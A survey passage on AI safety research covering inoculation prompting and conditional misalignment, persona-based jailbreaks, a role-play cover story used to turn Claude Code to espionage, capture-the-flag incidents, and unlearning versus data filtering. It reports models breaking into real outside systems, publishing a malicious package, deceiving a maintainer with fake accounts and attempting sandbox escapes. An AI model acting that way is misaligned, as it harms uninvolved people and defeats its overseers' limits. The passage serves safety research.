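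In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on other faults, including toxic replies and excessive agreement with the user. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model entirely on programs that cheated by passing the one visible test but failing on other inputs. With two of the four inoculating instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. It had apparently learned general programming skills from the examples without learning most of the cheating. Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested.

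The method has several known limits:

- The developer has to know what the unwanted behaviour is, because the instruction must describe it.
- Small changes of wording can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".
- Early experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that the protection may weaken as training goes on.
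- In two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when someone asked it to. One of the two also became more willing to follow harmful requests in general.
- Kaczér and colleagues found that it protected a Qwen model with 32 billion weights better than one with 7 billion. In their tests it also hindered learning of the narrow behaviour, which Tan and colleagues had not found.

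The greater willingness to obey bad requests is the most problematic of these for a defending model. Inoculation ties the behaviour to an instruction, and an attacker can write such an instruction.

Anthropic has used inoculation in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers found it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in a realistic reinforcement-learning setting. The models in that setting had learned reward hacking, or earning rewards by cheating at a task instead of doing it.

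### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Tan and colleagues had already noticed that some prompts revived the suppressed behaviour. Oddly, one of them was an instruction to write secure code. Dubiński and colleagues studied the problem systematically and found it after every common remedy they tried. They call it conditional misalignment. These are some of their results, with the share of misaligned answers to ordinary questions and to the same questions with a cue from the training:

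| Training | Model | No cue | With cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that users openly asked for | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% | Mention of a class and a legitimate purpose |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | Request to answer as a piece of Python text |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | Same |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41% | Same |

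Mixing good examples into the training data mostly hid the problem. Training on good examples afterwards worked far better, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal on the usual questions. But even 10,000 good answers did not completely remove the problem when the cue was present.

Inoculated models were the least predictable. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers even under harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on harmless facts that fitted Hitler's biography, with the inoculating instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models almost never claimed to be Hitler without such an instruction at test time,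 but did so nearly every time with it, compared with 31 per cent for models that had not been inoculated. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the claim. The results varied widely between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation worked much better, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

Two changes to the training reduced misaligned answers. The first was having the model write its own training examples. GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculating instruction restored, it gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had written the examples itself, and 21.6 per cent if another model had written them. The second change was including the reasoning behind each answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1 per cent of the time when trained with the reasoning, and 6.3 per cent when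 the researchers removed it from the same examples. Reinforcement learning normally has both features, which may partly explain why Anthropic's results were so much better.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives the behaviour more strongly when it puts the model into an internal state closer to the one the inoculating instruction produced. Similarity in wording predicted this less well, so a developer can't rely on reading a prompt to judge whether it is safe.

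*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine bad behaviour to contexts marked with an invented word for quarantine, but the behaviour also appeared in other contexts. On one set of questions, misalignment rose from 0.21 with no cue to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.51 for a quarantine. Security testers use the words "sandbox" and "simulation" routinely, so ordinary defensive work could trigger bad behaviour in a model trained this way.

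Researchers have started to propose repairs. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculating instruction only to examples that contain the bad behaviour, and pairs the clean examples with a wide range of other prompts, including some that give the opposite instruction. This is meant to teach the model to misbehave only when given the exact inoculating instruction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains an inoculated model to respond to prompts containing the instruction as it would without it. The second method would suit a developer who wants to eliminate the behaviour, but a red team needs some way to call up the attacking role.

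### What this implies for red-team training

Red-team training is closer to the teaching examples than to the original insecure-code experiment. Self-RedTeam tells the model openly that its job is to write an attack. The model reasons before it answers and learns from its own attempts, and it spends about two-thirds of its practice defending. All of this should make a general change of character less likely.

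Practice at attacking could still cause a change in behaviour that appears only when the model is given a cue. With open requests and a mixture of good and bad behaviour, Dubiński and colleagues found models that passed the usual tests but failed when given a cue. For Self-RedTeam, the natural cue would be something like the attacker's instructions. The model learned to write attacks under those instructions, but it might also lie to its user or give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects while they are in place, as the insecure-code models did.

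Training a model with rewards instead of examples does not generally protect it from becoming misaligned. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving bad advice or insecure code, and it became misaligned although it was never shown an example of a bad answer. Some of its reasoning mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". But nobody in those exchanges had asked for bad answers, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of carelessly designed rewards than about those of a red-team exercise with clear instructions.

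The self-play research has not settled this question, because it mostly tested other things. Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and withstanding three kinds of automated attack, and they checked its conversation, reasoning and general knowledge. They did not include the open-ended questions that reveal emergent misalignment. La Malfa and colleagues, and Paulus and colleagues, also left out those questions when they compared their own methods with Self-RedTeam on attacks, refusals and general ability.

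Of Liu and colleagues' tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring this. It checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Models trained to write insecure code do worse on it, so a sharp drop would have been a bad sign, but a normal score is weak evidence that a model's behaviour elsewhere is unchanged. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model did as well as the original on TruthfulQA and gave no misaligned answers to the questions usually used to test for misalignment. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

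Liu and colleagues already trained matching models that only defended, so a proper test would take fairly little extra work. Researchers could put the eight open questions to both kinds of model, first without and then with parts of the attacker's instructions in the prompt. If the models that had practised attacking gave more misaligned answers, the practice would be the likely cause. The test should also cover deception and sabotage, because Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat at programming scored zero for misalignment on their open questions but had become more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight. The model's toxic persona feature had also become more active, so it would make sense to check that feature too.

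The results would matter most for a model used as a monitor. A monitor reads transcripts full of attacks, attackers' instructions and mentions of sandboxes, which are the most likely triggers for a conditional fault in a model that has practised attacking. If the model has such a fault, it could appear during monitoring but never in ordinary conversation.

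## How role-play and assigned roles turn a defending model to attack

A prompt can make a model attack, even if nobody has trained it to do harm, by giving it a role in which attacking seems appropriate. In a role-play jailbreak, the role is a trick. But testers also give models an attacker's role for good reasons, and in 2026 several models in that role broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

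### Why staying in character competes with refusing

A model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, but only the helpful assistant is trained to decline harmful requests, so refusing is largely a habit of that character. When a prompt asks the model to speak as someone else, following the instruction and staying in character both favour answering as that person would, while refusal training favours declining.

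Developers can't solve this by forbidding role-play, because it has many honest uses. Novelists want convincing criminals, and a company may want a simulated fraudster for its staff to practise on. A prompt that assigns a character is ordinary, and a harmful request that follows can look like part of a job the model has already accepted.

Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues automated this kind of attack in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023). They had a language model write prompts that steered a target model into playing a character likely to comply with a particular kind of harmful request. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 42.5 per cent of the time with these prompts and 0.23 per cent of the time without them. The prompts also worked on Claude 2 (61 per cent) and Vicuna (35.9 per cent).

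Later open models still had this weakness. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested Qwen 3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2, in versions with 27 to 70 billion weights, on 1,100 combinations of a role and a harmful question from a collection by Shah and colleagues. The models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time with the role, but only 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the time without it. All three models date from 2024 or 2025 and are much smaller than today's leading systems, which may well resist these particular prompts better.

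A role can also get a model to attack other models. In early 2025, researchers at Scale AI jailbroke refusal-trained models so that they would jailbreak others, including copies of themselves.

### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues looked inside the three open models to see what happens when they take on a role. Their method resembles the one for persona vectors, but it measures how far a model has moved from its usual character instead of how far it has moved towards a bad one. They did the following:

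1. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost.
2. They put the same 240 questions to the model under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per character. One question asked what the model thought of people who take credit for others' work.
3. Another model judged whether each answer was in character, and they threw out the answers that were not.
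4. They averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers to get one vector for each character.
5. They put the same questions to the model without a character, to get a vector for the ordinary assistant.

The assistant axis is then

*v* = *a* − *r*

where *a* is the average activation of the ordinary assistant and *r* is the average of the vectors for all the characters that the model fully played.

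This calculation would produce a direction even if that direction meant nothing, so they also searched for the direction along which the characters differed most, without using information about which one was the assistant. In all three models, this direction was close to the assistant axis. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and ghosts, bards and hermits at the other. The ordinary assistant was close to the edge, at a distance of no more than 3 per cent of the full range.

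Much of this structure seems to come from pretraining. Gemma's characters varied in nearly the same ways in a version that had not been trained as an assistant. When Lu and colleagues pushed pretrained models towards the assistant end, the models more often produced first-person descriptions of therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. Later training apparently builds the assistant partly from these roles.

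Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position on the axis affects its behaviour by pushing its activations in each direction while it answered. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its own name and maker. When they pushed it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Pushing models towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to the role-play jailbreaks, and the models mostly gave harmless answers that stayed on the subject. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt a business, it proposed a boycott instead of the vandalism it had suggested before.

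Moving away from its usual assistant character seems to weaken a model's restraint, but whether it then becomes harmful also depends on the role it is playing. In another experiment, a first message gave the model a role and an unrelated question, and a second message asked for something harmful. The further the first answer was from the assistant character, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

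Lu and colleagues then limited how far a model could move, which they call activation capping. At selected layers, they replaced each activation *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If the model is above *τ*, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If *τ* is 5 and the model is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises its position to 5. The best setting for *τ* was close to the ordinary assistant's average position.

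Capping Qwen and Llama in this way cut harmful answers to the role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, reports a reduction of roughly 50 per cent in its summary. The models did as well as before on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. If the starting rates were like those of the three models, a 60 per cent cut would still leave harmful answers to between 26 and 35 per cent of the jailbreaks.

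Capping may also do little against a role that is close to the assistant. A security tester is more like an evaluator or analyst than a ghost, so assigning this role might hardly move the model along the axis. In Qwen, the hacker, spy and saboteur were among the characters that stood out most along a different direction, which ran roughly from empathetic to blunt. An attacker who wants a model's help with a break-in therefore has good reason to assign it a legitimate job.

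### A cover story about defensive testing

In 2025, the operators of a real espionage campaign used role-play to turn a model to attack. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

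The human operators chose the targets and then had to persuade Claude to take part. Anthropic writes that "the key was role-play". The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. According to Anthropic's shorter account, they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

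Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

The cover story gave Claude a defender's job, testing a client's network for weaknesses. A model that sincerely followed the rule "attack only when defending" could still have done everything the operators wanted. The rule protects people only if the model can check whether the work it is asked to do is really defensive.

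A claim that anyone can type is poor evidence. By Bayes' rule,

odds of honesty after the claim = odds before × *P*(claim given honest) / *P*(claim given attacker)

where each *P* is the probability that a person of that kind would make the claim. An honest tester will nearly always say that the work is authorised. Once attackers learn that saying so helps, they will nearly always say it too. The fraction is then close to 1, and the claim leaves the odds where they were. A useful check has to rest on something that an attacker can't easily produce, such as confirmation from the organisation that owns the network.

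Even a good check on the claim would not have fully solved the problem, because a model given one small task at a time may have no sign that anything needs checking. The split-up jailbreaks in *Reflections and Fragments* exploit the same lack of context. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long, and at its peak the requests often came several times a second. That pattern was visible to the company but probably not to Claude in any one session.

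Anthropic argues that the abilities used in the campaign also make Claude crucial for defence, and its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the evidence. That is a good reason to give some defenders a model with attack skills, but a much weaker reason to rely on the model to identify those defenders from a conversation.

### Four tests that reached real systems

The espionage group lied about the role, but in four later incidents the attacker's role was genuine, and the models acted on it where it did not apply. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026 and the fourth in September, when it published a long assessment of all four. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag.

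According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the misconfiguration gave them access. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. Some runs lasted more than a day.

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run failing to find the flag on the intended target, a fictional company's chat service. It then found a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the website and its users were real but attacked anyway, downloading user data and deleting an account. Opus 4.7 made the same mistake in four separate runs.

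Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, went to the greatest lengths. It had read that someone at the fictional target would install a certain package from PyPI, the main public library of packages for the Python programming language. No package of that name existed, so it tried to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, but most email providers required a phone number. It tried payment details and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, then found an email service that didn't require one.

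PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company that was scanning new software for malware. The scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "not okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet around it was simulated.

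The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its assigned target shut down on schedule partway through the exercise. The model went looking for the target, reached the internet, and ran many tests to check whether it was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. It took neighbouring machines to be other contestants' targets and broke into one. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

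The incident that came to light in September involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit the exercise, but another misconfiguration stopped the quit command from working. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others, largely because the model kept trying to quit.

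In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it had trusted the models' own statements too much. It blamed the incidents on recklessness and on the motivated reasoning it had identified in August, which it now called biased reasoning.

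Several facts make the break-ins less alarming. The models could reach those systems only because the testers had not sealed the environment as intended, and Anthropic says its usual cyber safeguards, which were off for the tests, would have blocked the three main incidents. Each model worked alone and kept to its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

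### What changed when researchers edited the evidence

Anthropic tested the models' explanations by resampling. Its researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, changed some of the evidence in front of it, and recorded whether it still went ahead. They studied three of the models closely, and each responded to something different:

| Model | How it described the real target | Evidence that made little difference | Evidence that stopped it |
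|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Strong signs that the internet was real | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a company | In most replays, the name of the real company | A sentence placed in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A record showing a long-established business | A note from the operator that access was forbidden |

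Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident individually, the copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions. Working on the task evidently affected how it interpreted the same material.

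Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. A line stating that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route in every replay, although in 22 per cent of them it began looking for a simulated way to do the same thing.

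Reminders about the limits of the exercise wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in front of it, but in 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since reading it. The other two models showed the same pattern. Clear limits set at the start of a role may therefore give weak protection many hours later, unless something repeats them or enforces them from outside.

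The internal research model had stopped by itself, which made it look like the best behaved of the three. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94 per cent chance within 500. If the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

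Researchers had much more success when they told this model it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. When they restarted it from the point where its target had disappeared, it gave up within four turns every time. From the later point where it had been debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40 per cent of the time. So the model attacked outsiders partly because its task was impossible and it had no approved way to stop.

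Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so extra proof made almost no difference. It had assumed that it had permission. When asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time, but when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those it only read information. The note from the operator cut the share to zero.

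Opus 4.7 mistook its role for permission, much as Claude had in the espionage campaign. However, nobody had deceived Opus 4.7 about who owned the company's website. Its job was to attack things, and it could reach the site. In replays of the key moments, it raised the question of ownership or authorisation only 1.5 per cent of the time.

### How often newer models do the same

Seven runs can't establish how common this behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the only way to find the flag lay outside the permitted limits. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. It also tested whether models would try to get out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during ordinary software work. These are the results for eight Claude models:

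| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5's successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were much less harmful than Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag exercise. But they were no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, so the figures seem to reflect one unusually bad model more than a steady improvement. The sandbox results improved more consistently. In replays of the incidents, at the point where the internal research model began attacking its neighbours, Mythos 5.1 held back about three times in four, while Opus 5 almost never did.

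The percentages depend heavily on the test. An automated examiner ran the exercises and tried to bring out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. In every harmful run, the model had stated, correctly, that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. Being right about this is not much of an excuse, even though a model that attacks a simulated company because it has correctly spotted the simulation may do no harm in the real world. The incidents happened because models had drawn the same conclusion when it was false.

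Anthropic did not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it regrets one training decision. It had developed exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with some of these exercises and another without. Staff found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic chose it. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of these exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the finished Mythos 5, on a scale where 10 is worst. Teaching a model when to give up seems to matter for whether it can safely take on an attacker's role.

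### A test with the internet deliberately switched on

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. No misconfiguration was involved. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as it usually did at the time, and the cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Across all 122 runs with several models, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

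In the worst run, Mythos 5 sent a malicious change to the maintainer of a real piece of software, then set up several fake accounts to press for its approval. It also tried to redirect other people's coding assistants with a prompt injection. Unlike in the four earlier incidents, the model was deceiving people outside the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

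Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this run for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model's earlier work is periodically condensed into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. They edited the summary to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation. They also stopped the model at the same point and asked it directly whether the attack would do harm.

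After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an order would normally come from the developer or the user, where it might carry more weight than a line in a summary.

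This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. Where the evidence was placed may explain much of the difference. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest result the model had received, whereas AISI edited a summary that was further back in the model's context with every step. Anthropic had already found that reminders become less effective within a few turns.

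Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, including Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment, which may partly explain why. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

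Many of the attacking runs contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The share that contained some ranged from 11 to 57 per cent, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 considered whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files.

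Apart from AISI's study, most of the detailed evidence about Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic, which made the model. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with access to transcripts and staff, and AISI is also sharing its own transcripts with METR. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a related document, but it relies only on Anthropic's text, so it can't confirm what happened in the incidents.

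Asking a model whether it would attack an outsider is a poor test of whether it can be trusted with an attacker's role. The models in AISI's study usually gave the right answer when interrupted and asked. A better test would run the model for many hours on a difficult exercise, with a real-looking target within reach and no legitimate way to finish, and see whether it stops.

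## Can dangerous knowledge be removed for good?

A developer can train a finished model to forget a dangerous subject (unlearning) or keep the subject out of the pretraining text (data filtering). Neither method stops someone who has the weights from teaching the model the subject again, so the protection in practice depends on how much work that takes. It has often taken very little after unlearning and much more after filtering, at least for factual knowledge in fairly small models. Skill at attacking software or other models is harder to remove by either method, because much of it comes from general ability at coding and reasoning.

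### How RMU makes a model forget

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to measure dangerous knowledge in models and then remove it. Their test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. To avoid helping attackers, experts wrote questions about material close to the truly dangerous material, such as an earlier step in the same research or one component of a weapon. The team also kept 122 biology questions private because they were too sensitive to publish. A model's scores on the private and public questions were similar, both before and after unlearning.

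Their unlearning method, RMU, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. It uses "forget" text on the dangerous subject and "retain" text from Wikipedia, and it minimises a loss with two parts:

*L*(forget) = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖² over the tokens *t* in the forget text

*L*(retain) = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* in the retain text

*L* = *L*(forget) + *α* · *L*(retain)

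A token is a word or part of a word. At one chosen layer, *h*(*t*) is the activation of the model being trained and *h*₀(*t*) is the frozen copy's. The vector **u** is a random direction fixed during training, *c* sets how far to push the activations along it, and *α* is the weight given to the retain text.

RMU has two parts. The first pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards a large, meaningless vector, which is hard for later layers to use. The second keeps its activations on ordinary text close to what they were. RMU changes the weights in only three layers, so it takes very little compute compared with pretraining.

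RMU brought three models close to 25 per cent on the dangerous questions, the score expected from guessing, with little effect on MMLU, a general exam:

| Model | Biology before | Biology after | Security before | Security after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 44.0% | 28.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 49.7% | 29.0% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
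| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 52.0% | 30.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

Probes that read the models' activations recovered the answers only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak got the correct answer from the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500. The jailbreak test used just one question from each subject, so it is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general.

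Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledged that because RMU changes only three layers, it might obscure knowledge more than remove it. They did not claim that it would withstand retraining after unlearning. They mainly had in mind companies that keep their weights private and could apply RMU just before offering a model to the public.

### How little it takes to undo unlearning

If a model has really lost some knowledge, training it on other subjects should not bring that knowledge back. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* by retraining Zephyr-7B, after unlearning with RMU, on ten passages from a collection designed to exclude the hazardous material. Unlearning had lowered the model's score on the dangerous biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent. Retraining raised it to 61.6 per cent, restoring about 92 per cent of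 the lost accuracy.

They did the same to a copy of Zephyr trained to refuse the dangerous questions but not put through unlearning. The ten passages raised its score from 27.9 to 57.0 per cent, recovering about 80 per cent of the loss. By this measure, RMU was no more durable than refusal training, the safeguard it was supposed to improve on.

Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge without changing the weights. When they removed certain directions from the model's activations as it ran, the score rose to 64.7 per cent, slightly higher than the original model's. When they instead added specially designed text to the start of the prompt, the score rose to 53.9 per cent. Neither method taught the model any biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

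A high multiple-choice score does not mean the model could help someone in practice. With some of these prompt openings, the model could hold a conversation but often gave wrong answers with great confidence. The openings that recovered the most knowledge did not always restore its ability to converse.

These results also cast doubt on using probes to check whether unlearning has worked. When Łucki and colleagues read answers from the model's intermediate layers, 31.8 per cent were correct after RMU and 48.2 per cent after refusal training. RMU hid the knowledge better from these probes, yet a little retraining recovered more of it after RMU than after refusal training.

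Some unlearning methods may remove more than others. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) found that the robustness of unlearning depends strongly on which parts of the model it edits. But a developer who relies on unlearning still has to show that the knowledge is gone, and a low score on the original questions is not enough to show that.

### Leaving the subject out of pretraining

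O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their full filter has three steps:

1. A language model draws up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms. It keeps the documents with fewer than two of them, which is more than 90 per cent of the total.
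3. A classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which ones to drop.

Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained two or more of the terms, which amounted to 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents.

The researchers found that the WMDP biology questions partly tested exam technique, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce the models' general knowledge.

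The 46 per cent figure also suggests that RMU disrupts a model's handling of the whole question rather than making it ignorant of biology. A model that knew no biology but was good at exams should score well above the 30 per cent or so that models score after RMU. Such disruption would also explain the gibberish.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on dangerous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. This is good evidence that filtering had prevented the models from learning the subject, rather than leaving hidden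 knowledge that retraining could uncover.

Attacking the filtered models by directly changing their activations was still surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, but not on the version without visible options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack had made the models better at taking multiple-choice tests.

For a determined attacker, 305 million tokens is also not a large amount. It is about 0.06 per cent of the text used to train the models, and the retraining took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run a hundred steps of retraining can almost certainly run thousands more. They think the real obstacle is finding good text on the subject. The WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together.

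They also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and added the results to the training text. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with biology to use shortcuts in the questions.

#### When the information is in the prompt

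O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers to measure how well a filtered model can use dangerous information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them do badly even with the abstract, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

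O'Brien and colleagues answer that the model would add little, because a person with the same search tool could find the information without it. This is a fair point about a chatbot that repeats what it finds, but it is less convincing for a capable agent that can read a technical paper and carry out the steps, since many people could find the paper but not use it.

### Filtering individual words

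A mostly harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, and a model can learn from very small amounts of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A developer who filters whole documents must either drop a lot of useful text or let some dangerous text through.

Rathi and Radford avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens. They labelled a sample of text with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network OpenAI used to find the toxic persona feature. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule let them mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". They then used these labels to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run, and applied it to all of the pretraining text.

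Ordinary pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token. The filtered version leaves the medical ones out of the loss:

*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ given the preceding text)

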